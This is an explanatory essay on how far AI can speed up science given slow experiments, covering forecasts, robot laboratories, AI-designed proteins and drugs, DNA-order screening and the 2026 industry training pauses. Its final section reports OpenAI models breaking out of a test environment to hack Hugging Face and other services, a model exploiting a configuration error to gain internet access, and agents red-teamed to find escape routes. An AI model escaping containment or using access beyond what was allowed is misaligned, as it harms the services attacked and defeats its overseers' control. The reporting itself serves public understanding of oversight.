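The best-known forecast that takes experiments into account is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The AI can direct experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He expects it to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate.

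Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as gene editing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. He also thinks most of them don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

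Amodei adds that people could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists adapted for editing genes. He writes that it had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. But in the 1980s researchers had seen only an odd repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. It was 2007 before they showed by experiment that it protects bacteria, and gene editing followed about five years later. Some of the delay came from a failure to make connections, but much of it came from having to find out what the pattern did.

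Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both would mean progress at least a hundred times faster than normal, but ten years leave time for several slow experiments in a row, and one year does not. A great many projects could also run side by side during those ten years, because Amdahl's law limits how quickly each project can finish, not how many can run at once.

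On clinical trials, Amodei argues that much of the slowness comes from drugs that barely work. Statistics supports him on the size of trials. A rough rule for comparing two groups of patients is

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the typical difference between patients (the standard deviation). With a d of 0.1, each group needs 1,600 patients. With a d of 1, it needs only 16. Testing safety is another matter. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 people taking it for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, however well the drug works. Some harms also take years to appear.

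Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through testing in about a year, and he has kept to that figure. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She calls this view common but flawed, and argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress today. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei also said that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That progress doesn't test his forecast for biology, which covers the 5 to 10 years after the AI he describes arrives.

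### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even after allowing for experiments and equipment. The decade would start soon, or possibly a few years, after AI can do as much research thinking as all human researchers together.

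They begin with a formula from economics:

rate of progress = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 means that doubling the effort less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The negative power means that ideas get harder to find. To keep progress ten times faster for a decade, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's research effort to rise ten-million-fold even in their cautious scenario.

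To allow for experiments, they split research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If P stays the same, thinking has to increase much more to achieve the same progress, so they allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below ten million.

But this formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work is 1, which means that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. With P unchanged, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking raises research effort about 79,000-fold. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, research effort could never rise more than 3.3-fold, and progress would start out at most 2.5 times faster. Uncertainty about the elasticity also made the forecasts for AI research so different,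 and it matters far more than the exact number of AI researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect P to stay the same. They think abundant AI would lead people to invest in equipment, run more experiments and eventually automate them with robots. In a footnote, they try a different model, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining experiments have to run one after another. In this model, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that here "the case no longer seems clear".

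### When one slow task holds back the rest

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) responds directly to Amodei's forecast. He treats research as a set of tasks and asks what happens when AI becomes extremely good at some of them. His main examples use an elasticity of 0.5, which he notes is the kind of averaging found in Amdahl's law. About a third of research spending goes on machines, materials, buildings and other non-labour inputs. If all of these became infinitely productive, research would progress 2.25 times faster. If AI could do this for only half of them, the figure would be 1.44.

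If everything other than labour became infinitely productive and AI also took over a quarter of people's research tasks, progress would be four times faster. It would be ten times faster if AI took over about half of the tasks, and 225 times faster if it took over nine-tenths. Jones therefore concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects enormous gains in mathematics and software, but possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

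The figure of 225 is too high for most laboratory science, because it depends on telescopes, centrifuges and buildings also becoming infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending stayed as productive as it is now, Jones's formula would give about 18.

Even Jones's lower figures may be optimistic in another respect. If a third of a job becomes instant, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 1.5 times. Jones gets 2.25, or 1.5 × 1.5, because he assumes the laboratory also spends the money it saves on speeding up the remaining tasks. That money can speed up sample preparation, since the laboratory can hire more people, but it can't shorten the wait for a mouse to grow old.

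Jones supports his choice of elasticity with a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found strong bottlenecks between the contributions of different team members, but this is only indirect evidence about thinking and experiments. He also points out that a computer now does calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is a useful warning, though AI could take over far more of an economist's work than calculation.

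Jones also disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how to add up progress in different fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast fields could produce a century of progress overall even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Jones answers that the economy depends on many kinds of goods and services, so the slowest fields increasingly limit the total. Both can be right, depending on what counts as a century of progress, since a hundred years of new mathematics would do little for a patient waiting for a cancer drug.

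### One technology at a time

Epoch AI proposes estimating one technology at a time under stated assumptions about the AI, which would avoid such totals. It suggests, for example, a space probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onward. A researcher might assume that each AI can replace a person working remotely and runs on a single AI chip, then see how the answer changes if there are more AIs or if they work a hundred times faster.

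Epoch AI knows of only one published estimate of this kind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and calculated that the system could double within weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest how fast industry might grow by comparing it to fruit flies, whose populations can double within days. Epoch AI prefers analyses like Binder's to comparisons with living things.

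Epoch AI cites the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to show that people can work out future technology on paper. In 1903 he calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases. Like Feynman's calculation about storage, Tsiolkovsky's didn't show how many trials the work would take, which forecasters have to estimate to predict AI's speed.

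Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. It argues that an estimate for less capable AI can still set an upper limit on how long a superintelligence would need. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could do it at least as fast. If the expert-level AIs could not, the estimate would show what delayed them. For an anti-ageing drug, the delay might come from mouse studies that have to run one after another, or from the lack of a reliable blood marker.

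## What has AI done in real laboratories?

By late 2026, AI systems had taken part in enough laboratory work to compare such forecasts with real projects. Each project required choosing a question, designing the experiments, carrying them out and checking the results. News reports of an AI "discovery" often leave out which of these steps the AI did.

### Two earlier robot laboratories

In 2009, Ross King of Aberystwyth University in Wales and his colleagues described Adam, a roomful of laboratory robots that studied yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes make the enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) for them. King's team chose this problem and gave Adam a logical model of yeast chemistry and data on genes from other species. Adam proposed a yeast gene that might make a given enzyme, picked a strain that lacked the gene, and tested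 how different nutrients affected the strain's growth. People only had to load supplies and clear away waste.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of them. The researchers confirmed its conclusions about one enzyme by hand. But they also found strong earlier evidence in the literature for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those questions as open because its database was incomplete. Several later AI systems have also rediscovered known results.

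The robot Adam could start more than a thousand yeast growth experiments a day, far more than a person could, but each still lasted up to five days because automation does not make yeast grow faster.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders of the kind found in batteries. Its researchers chose 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program interpreted X-ray measurements to identify the products. If a recipe failed, the software proposed another. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had tried about 350 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the compounds, which the team described as novel.

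A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found that the calculations often placed two metals in separate, regular positions in the crystal. In the actual powder, the metals had probably mixed at random, which made it a known material. The X-ray patterns of the two versions can look very similar, and the automatic analysis was too crude to distinguish them.

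Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what a laboratory could do without human help. The work did show that robots can try recipes quickly, but a fast laboratory with an unreliable check has the same problem as a model trained with a flawed verifier. Specialists had to recheck the results by hand, which used up some of the time the robots had saved.

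### Thirty thousand mixtures

In the A-Lab, specialised programs chose the recipes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe giving that job to a general language model. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The companies chose the goal of making a protein more cheaply without living cells. This method adds DNA encoding the protein to a mixture of salts, energy sources and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria). The test protein glows, so a machine can measure how much of it each mixture produces.

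GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then combined the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates. Smith and colleagues put the total at 29,527 mixtures, although their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008.

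The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for another research group's best reported recipe. Each litre cost about 23% less than the earlier recipe and yielded 27% more protein, which together account for the 40% saving quoted in the headlines.

People also improved the experiment themselves. GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, and Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions to fix this. They also bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the other group's paper. Cost and yield both improved sharply in the next round, but because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. Of the $276 saved per gram, only $34 came from cheaper reagents, and the rest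 came from the lysate and DNA, both of which people had just improved.

Before it saw the other group's paper, GPT-5 had already proposed several of the ingredients that made that group's recipe cheap.

The robots' measurements were also an imperfect guide to the final result. The winning mixture gave about 3 grams of protein per litre in small, hand-filled tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because it got less oxygen there. Of the six best mixtures in the tubes, it had the lowest yield in the plates. The researchers might have overlooked it if they had relied on the plates alone.

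OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and presents automated laboratories as a way to remove it. The project's timings partly support this. Six consecutive 20-hour reactions take only five days, so most of the six months must have gone on other work, such as preparing materials, running hundreds of plates and improving the process. More robots and better organisation could shorten much of that work, but they could do little to speed up a project that needed six rounds of mouse studies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant, and the companies optimised the recipe for only one protein, which was unusually easy to measure.

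### How much automated laboratories can do

Robot laboratories have not become thousands of times faster since Adam. The table compares the three projects above with a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool, which tested catalysts in 2020 by moving between the same instruments that people used:

| Laboratory | What it tested | Tests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | Yeast growth | More than 1,000 at full capacity |
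| Liverpool robot (2020) | Light-driven catalysts | 86 (688 in 8 days) |
| A-Lab (2023) | Recipes for powders | About 20 |
| Ginkgo with GPT-5 (2026) | Protein-making mixtures | About 160, each in four copies |

These figures can't be ranked fairly, because heating a powder takes more handling than growing yeast, and because the last three are averages over whole projects while Adam's is a maximum. But the figures do show that the number of tests depends on the equipment and the type of experiment, and a better language model doesn't change either by itself.

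A laboratory can sometimes get more information from each test. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny crystals in a flowing liquid. It keeps changing the ingredients and takes a measurement every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. They reported collecting at least ten times as much data as with their earlier method. This is one of the improvements that *Think Twice* proposed in 2013. It works only if the useful changes happen quickly enough to measure.

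### Ideas that people already had

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, which uses copies of the company's Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The system has no robots. Scientists choose the question and do all the laboratory work.

In the best-known test, José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had worked on the problem for about a decade and had not yet published their answer, which was that the pieces take tails from various viruses. The co-scientist took two days and ranked the same explanation first. But an earlier paper by the group had described the pieces taking tails from viruses, and Penadés acknowledged that the parts of the answer had appeared separately in print. The system had combined them, as Swanson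 did with findings on fish oil.

Comparing two days with ten years exaggerates the gain, because the team spent much of those ten years doing experiments to show that the explanation was true. Starting with the idea might have spared them some failed attempts, but they would still have had to test it.

Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University used the system to look for new uses of existing drugs in liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system suggested three types of drug. Peltz's team tested them on small clusters of human liver cells, and two of the three reduced the signs of scarring. Two drug targets that Peltz had picked himself did not work. There were too few candidates to show that the system chooses better than an expert, and a drug that works on a cluster of cells may still fail in patients. The results do suggest that the system can propose tests worth doing.

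Anthropic made a similar announcement in September 2026, but the AI had more freedom. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 separate sessions, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

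One of the reports described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. A second gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, somewhat like those in CRISPR, sit next to the enzyme's gene. An AI agent noticed the pattern while reading the raw DNA, then counted the repeats and searched the literature for similar systems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The claimed discovery was the wider system, including the repeats and the second gene's protein.

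Anthropic's staff did all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found that cells copy the repeats into distinct short RNAs. But as Constantin reports, they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or works on those RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. The company's paper had not been peer reviewed when it was announced.

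A few days later, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. His group identified the RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had given Claude drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

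Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Outsiders can't check the last two statements. The record of the search could show which data the agents opened, but not whether something in the model's training made the agents more likely to notice the pattern.

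Whoever found the system first, the clues were in existing DNA records and a 2022 experiment. This counts against strong versions of the missing-data claim, because those records held something that hardly anyone had noticed. AI made the search faster, with Claude going through the records in less than a day, but finding out what the enzyme does will take experiments, and Mestre's group had been studying it for four years.

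### Proteins that work in the laboratory

AI can now design proteins for laboratories to test, as well as suggest what to test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Anthropic chose 15 targets and gave Claude its initial instructions, and Claude then ran the design software with little human help. Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company that took part in the project, argues that AI will need automated laboratories to learn from physical results.

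Enterprise DNA (2026), a company blog, reports that 354 of 1,320 protein designs (about 27%) attached to their targets, and puts the usual rate at 10–15%. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets, but success rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Many of the targets were well studied, which probably helped. In *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Abdullahi expects the larger test to come outside benchmark campaigns like this one.

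A higher success rate reduces the number of tests needed. If each design has an independent 12% chance of working, a laboratory needs to test 24 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 27%, it needs to test only 10. But laboratories usually test dozens of designs side by side, so testing 10 instead of 24 mainly saves money. It saves much time only if the laboratory would otherwise have needed another round of tests.

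AI can also speed up the analysis. In a separate example from Anthropic, Claude wrote a report on a chemical sample within 25 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement, although a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to analyse such a sample. So most of the four days went on something else, perhaps waiting for a chemist to be free. An AI that is always available could avoid such waits even if it worked no faster than a person.

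Attaching to a target is also a fairly simple job for a protein. A team led by Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for developing CRISPR gene editing, used AI to design an enzyme that both attaches to DNA and cuts it. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that the design was unlike any known natural enzyme. The researchers had to make and test the enzyme to find out that it worked.

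### A drug in patients

Drug development involves the slowest tests of these cases. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, chose to work on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its software analysed biological data and scientific literature, then identified a protein, TNIK, that researchers had not previously tried to block in this disease. Another program generated molecules that might block it. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them, and after about 18 months the company had a drug candidate, now called rentosertib.

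Insilico named the candidate in early 2021 and announced the results of a trial in patients in November 2024. Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the full results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. At hospitals in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could breathe out. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

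This result is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The difference between the two averages is about 0.64 times the typical difference between patients, so by the rule of thumb from the discussion of Amodei's forecast, the trial needed about 40 patients in each group, more than twice as many as it had. Late-stage trials in this disease usually follow patients for a year, because doctors need to know whether a treatment slows the damage for longer than a few weeks.

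AI therefore helped most in the 18 months before the company had a candidate. The next stages took well over three years, and the drug still had to pass a larger trial and get regulators' approval. Suppose an ordinary drug takes four years to design and eight to test and approve. Cutting the design stage to 18 months would reduce the total from 12 years to nine and a half, making the process only about 1.26 times as fast.

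Better drugs might save more time by failing less often, as Amodei expects. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of trials of drugs that AI had helped to discover. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, a much higher rate than usual. In the second, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the不 idea that researchers have become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but still have trouble identifying which proteins matter in a disease, which only trials in people can settle.

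Promising results from an early trial may also mislead. After a computer analysis of cell images, the American company Recursion developed an existing compound, REC-994, as a treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It gave up on the compound in 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

The AI-assisted drug closest to approval may be zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two late-stage trials. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. By the end of 2025, US regulators had not given full approval to any drug discovered by AI.

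### The argument against AI scientists

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues accept that AI is useful to human scientists but argue that current systems can't run the whole process of discovery alone. They exclude mathematics, where a proof checker gives an answer within seconds. Their main example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. A calculation in that search takes hours, and making the material can take months. They object on four grounds: the choice of problems, missing knowledge, the similarity of ideas and poor testing.

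#### Choosing problems

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI draws researchers towards problems that are easy to measure. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who relied on numbers such as enemy deaths to judge the Vietnam War. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. The study also found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied.

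None of the cases above fully answers this objection. People chose the yeast genes, the powders, the cost of a protein and the lung disease as problems to work on. Claude's enzyme search comes closest, because the agents opened new lines of inquiry themselves and found the repeats while pursuing a side question, but people had told them what kind of enzyme to look for. Who chooses the problem matters for claims of autonomy. It matters less for the experimental bottleneck, because choosing a problem rarely takes as long as solving it, and a person could give an AI a list of important diseases in an afternoon.

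#### Knowledge that papers leave out

Scientific papers leave out tacit knowledge and most failed experiments, and Bisht and colleagues argue that AI can't learn either by reading more papers. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

The Ginkgo project partly answers this objection. GPT-5 received the results of thousands of poor mixtures as well as the good ones, which gave it the failure data that papers lack. But people fixed the unreliable pipetting and the solids that formed in a stock solution. Adam and the A-Lab could also learn from failed tests. An automated laboratory may therefore be able to collect this knowledge for one procedure within a few months, but it would have to start again for a very different one. Bisht and colleagues suggest sharing such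 records by having AI systems register every hypothesis publicly before testing it.

#### Models that think alike

Bisht and colleagues expect that training models on people's preferences pushes the models' ideas towards the consensus. To test this, they gave 12 leading models about a hundred papers in materials science and biology and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these lists to measure how similar the answers were. On the materials papers, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models were almost as similar, at 0.64. Ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten answers from ten models contained only 3.6.

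So asking several models gives less variety than one might hope. But Bisht and colleagues compared the models only with one another, which can't show that AI is less original than people. Ten specialists who read the same paper might also propose similar follow-up work. The test also can't show why the models agree, since models that learn from similar text might agree even before they are trained on people's preferences.

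This problem is less severe in other kinds of AI. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects cases in which AI surprised its developers. In one, a program designed quantum experiments with light by searching through arrangements of equipment instead of imitating what physicists had written. Experts at first dismissed some of its proposals as impossible, but later work showed that they were sound. Rentosertib's unusual target also suggests that AI need not stick to the most popular ideas, although people decided which of the software's proposals to pursue.

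#### Tests that leave out the world

Most tests of scientific AI require one correct answer, but a real investigation may take months and change direction several times. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and changed their minds after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. In a slow laboratory, an agent that did this could waste months on an idea its own results had already refuted.

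The same study found that the choice of underlying model explained 41.4% of the difference in success, while the software built around it explained only 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues conclude from this that better supporting software won't fix the problem. But the result also suggests that better models might, which is in tension with their claim that progress requires a change in the basic design.

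They overstate their case when they write that current systems cannot use physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. Three months before their paper appeared, GPT-5 received measurements from a real laboratory after every round and used them to design the next mixtures. Their objection is stronger when a system has to explain a result than when it only has to find a recipe that works. GPT-5 could lower the cost of a protein without understanding why a mixture worked, but a researcher with a disappointing battery material has to find out whether the theory, the sample or the measurement is wrong. The A-Lab went wrong when it had to make this kind of judgement about its powders.

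## Could people limit AI by refusing to help it?

GPT-5 could not have run its protein experiments if Ginkgo's staff had stopped preparing the solutions, and nobody would have tested Claude's enzyme if Anthropic's biologists had declined. A refusal can delay an AI for longer than an experiment would, because it can last as long as people keep it up.

People could withhold three things from AI: physical help, such as laboratory work or the use of a machine; the means to develop it further, such as chips, electricity and training runs; and knowledge. Refusing an AI laboratory work does not slow its training, and cancelling a training run does not affect the models a company already has.

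### What AI still needs from people

| What AI needs | Who could refuse it | When a refusal would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power companies, data-centre operators | Almost at once |
| Permission to act on a system | The system's owner | At once |
| Laboratory work | Technicians, laboratory owners | At the next experiment |
| Materials for experiments | Suppliers | When stocks run out |
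| New chips | Chip makers, governments | When the existing chips are no longer enough |
| Maintenance | Engineers, makers of spare parts | Gradually, over months or years |

AI depends on people to maintain its hardware, but this gives them little immediate power over it. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 processors. Unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, interrupted the training 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to do substantial work by hand only three times. If 9% of a data centre's processors failed for good each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be running after seven years, though the cooling might fail much sooner.

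New chips depend on very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. If either company stopped production, growth in computing power would slow sharply, but AI could keep using the chips it already has.

### Checks on DNA orders

Companies that make DNA have the best-developed controls on physical help. A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it online or prints it on a benchtop machine, and an AI would often need the same service to alter an organism. The supplier can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is.

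In the United States this was mostly voluntary until recently. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes health department guidance, which recommends that suppliers verify customers and keep records when dangerous sequences are transferred. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, check all but the shortest orders with an approved program, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved program hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline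 use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals that take no federal research money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend the checks to the whole market.

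王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports three specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency responsible for much of the work would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the rules to make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that they apply only in the United States and leave out the many benchtop machines laboratories already own.

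Other countries may follow without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). That could still leave almost a fifth that don't, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep outsiders from finding out which ones those are.

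All these checks screen for dangerous biology, whether a person or an AI designed it. An AI's order for DNA that encodes a harmless protein would pass, as it should. The checks might prevent a biological disaster, but they would hardly slow an AI's progress in science.

Remote laboratories, also called cloud laboratories, carry out experiments that customers send over the internet. They suit an AI because it can send instructions as easily as a person can. The November policy controls what federally funded laboratories buy but doesn't cover which customers they work for. A US Treasury proposal from October names cloud laboratories, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). It would restrict Americans' dealings with certain foreign businesses that develop such technology, but would not require laboratories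 to check their customers. A remote laboratory could still choose to check them, and it would have more information than a DNA supplier because it receives the whole procedure.

### What a permission delay does

A check can slow an AI even if the answer is always yes. Luuk, who separated the digital routes to catastrophe from the physical ones, added such delays to his simulation of researchers testing hypotheses. He made ten of the 100 real hypotheses subject to authorisation, choosing ones that many others depended on. In the digital version, authorisation made each of those tests take 20 times as long as usual, and in the physical version five times as long. The average times to find everything were:

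| | Superintelligence | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 10.5 | 90.3 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 51.5 | 146 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no delays | 979 | 8,753 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 1,846 | 10,093 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisation slows a superintelligence disproportionately, which is true of the ratios. In the digital version, though, the delays added less time for the superintelligence (41 units) than for the ordinary researcher (56 units). The superintelligence's relative advantage shrank because it had been wasting so little time before the delays were added. It still finished in about a third of the time the ordinary researcher needed.

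Longer delays would shrink the advantage further. If authorisation added 1,000 units to both times, the superintelligence would be only 8% faster, but it would still finish. Every request in the model succeeds once the agent has waited long enough, and superintelligent and ordinary researchers end up knowing about the same amount. To stop an agent from testing a hypothesis, somebody would have to keep refusing its requests, which would also prevent it from discovering anything that depends on that hypothesis. The simulation doesn't include such refusals. It also leaves out competition, so it can't show what happens if one developer accepts the delays and another doesn't.

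### The pauses of 2026

The people who build AI are among those best placed to withhold what it needs to develop. In 2026, two leading companies held back some of their own work, which gives some evidence about how such a refusal works.

OpenAI paused some of its AI training after an accident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped trial-and-error training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" in research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors. Smaller training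 runs and evaluations continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier parts of its trial-and-error training for several weeks. On 12 September its head, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed.

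Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, although OpenAI didn't say so publicly until 23 October.

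| What the company stopped | For how long | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI: its largest planned trial-and-error run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic: riskier trial-and-error training | Several weeks in the summer | Less risky training |
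| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic: main training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller research projects |

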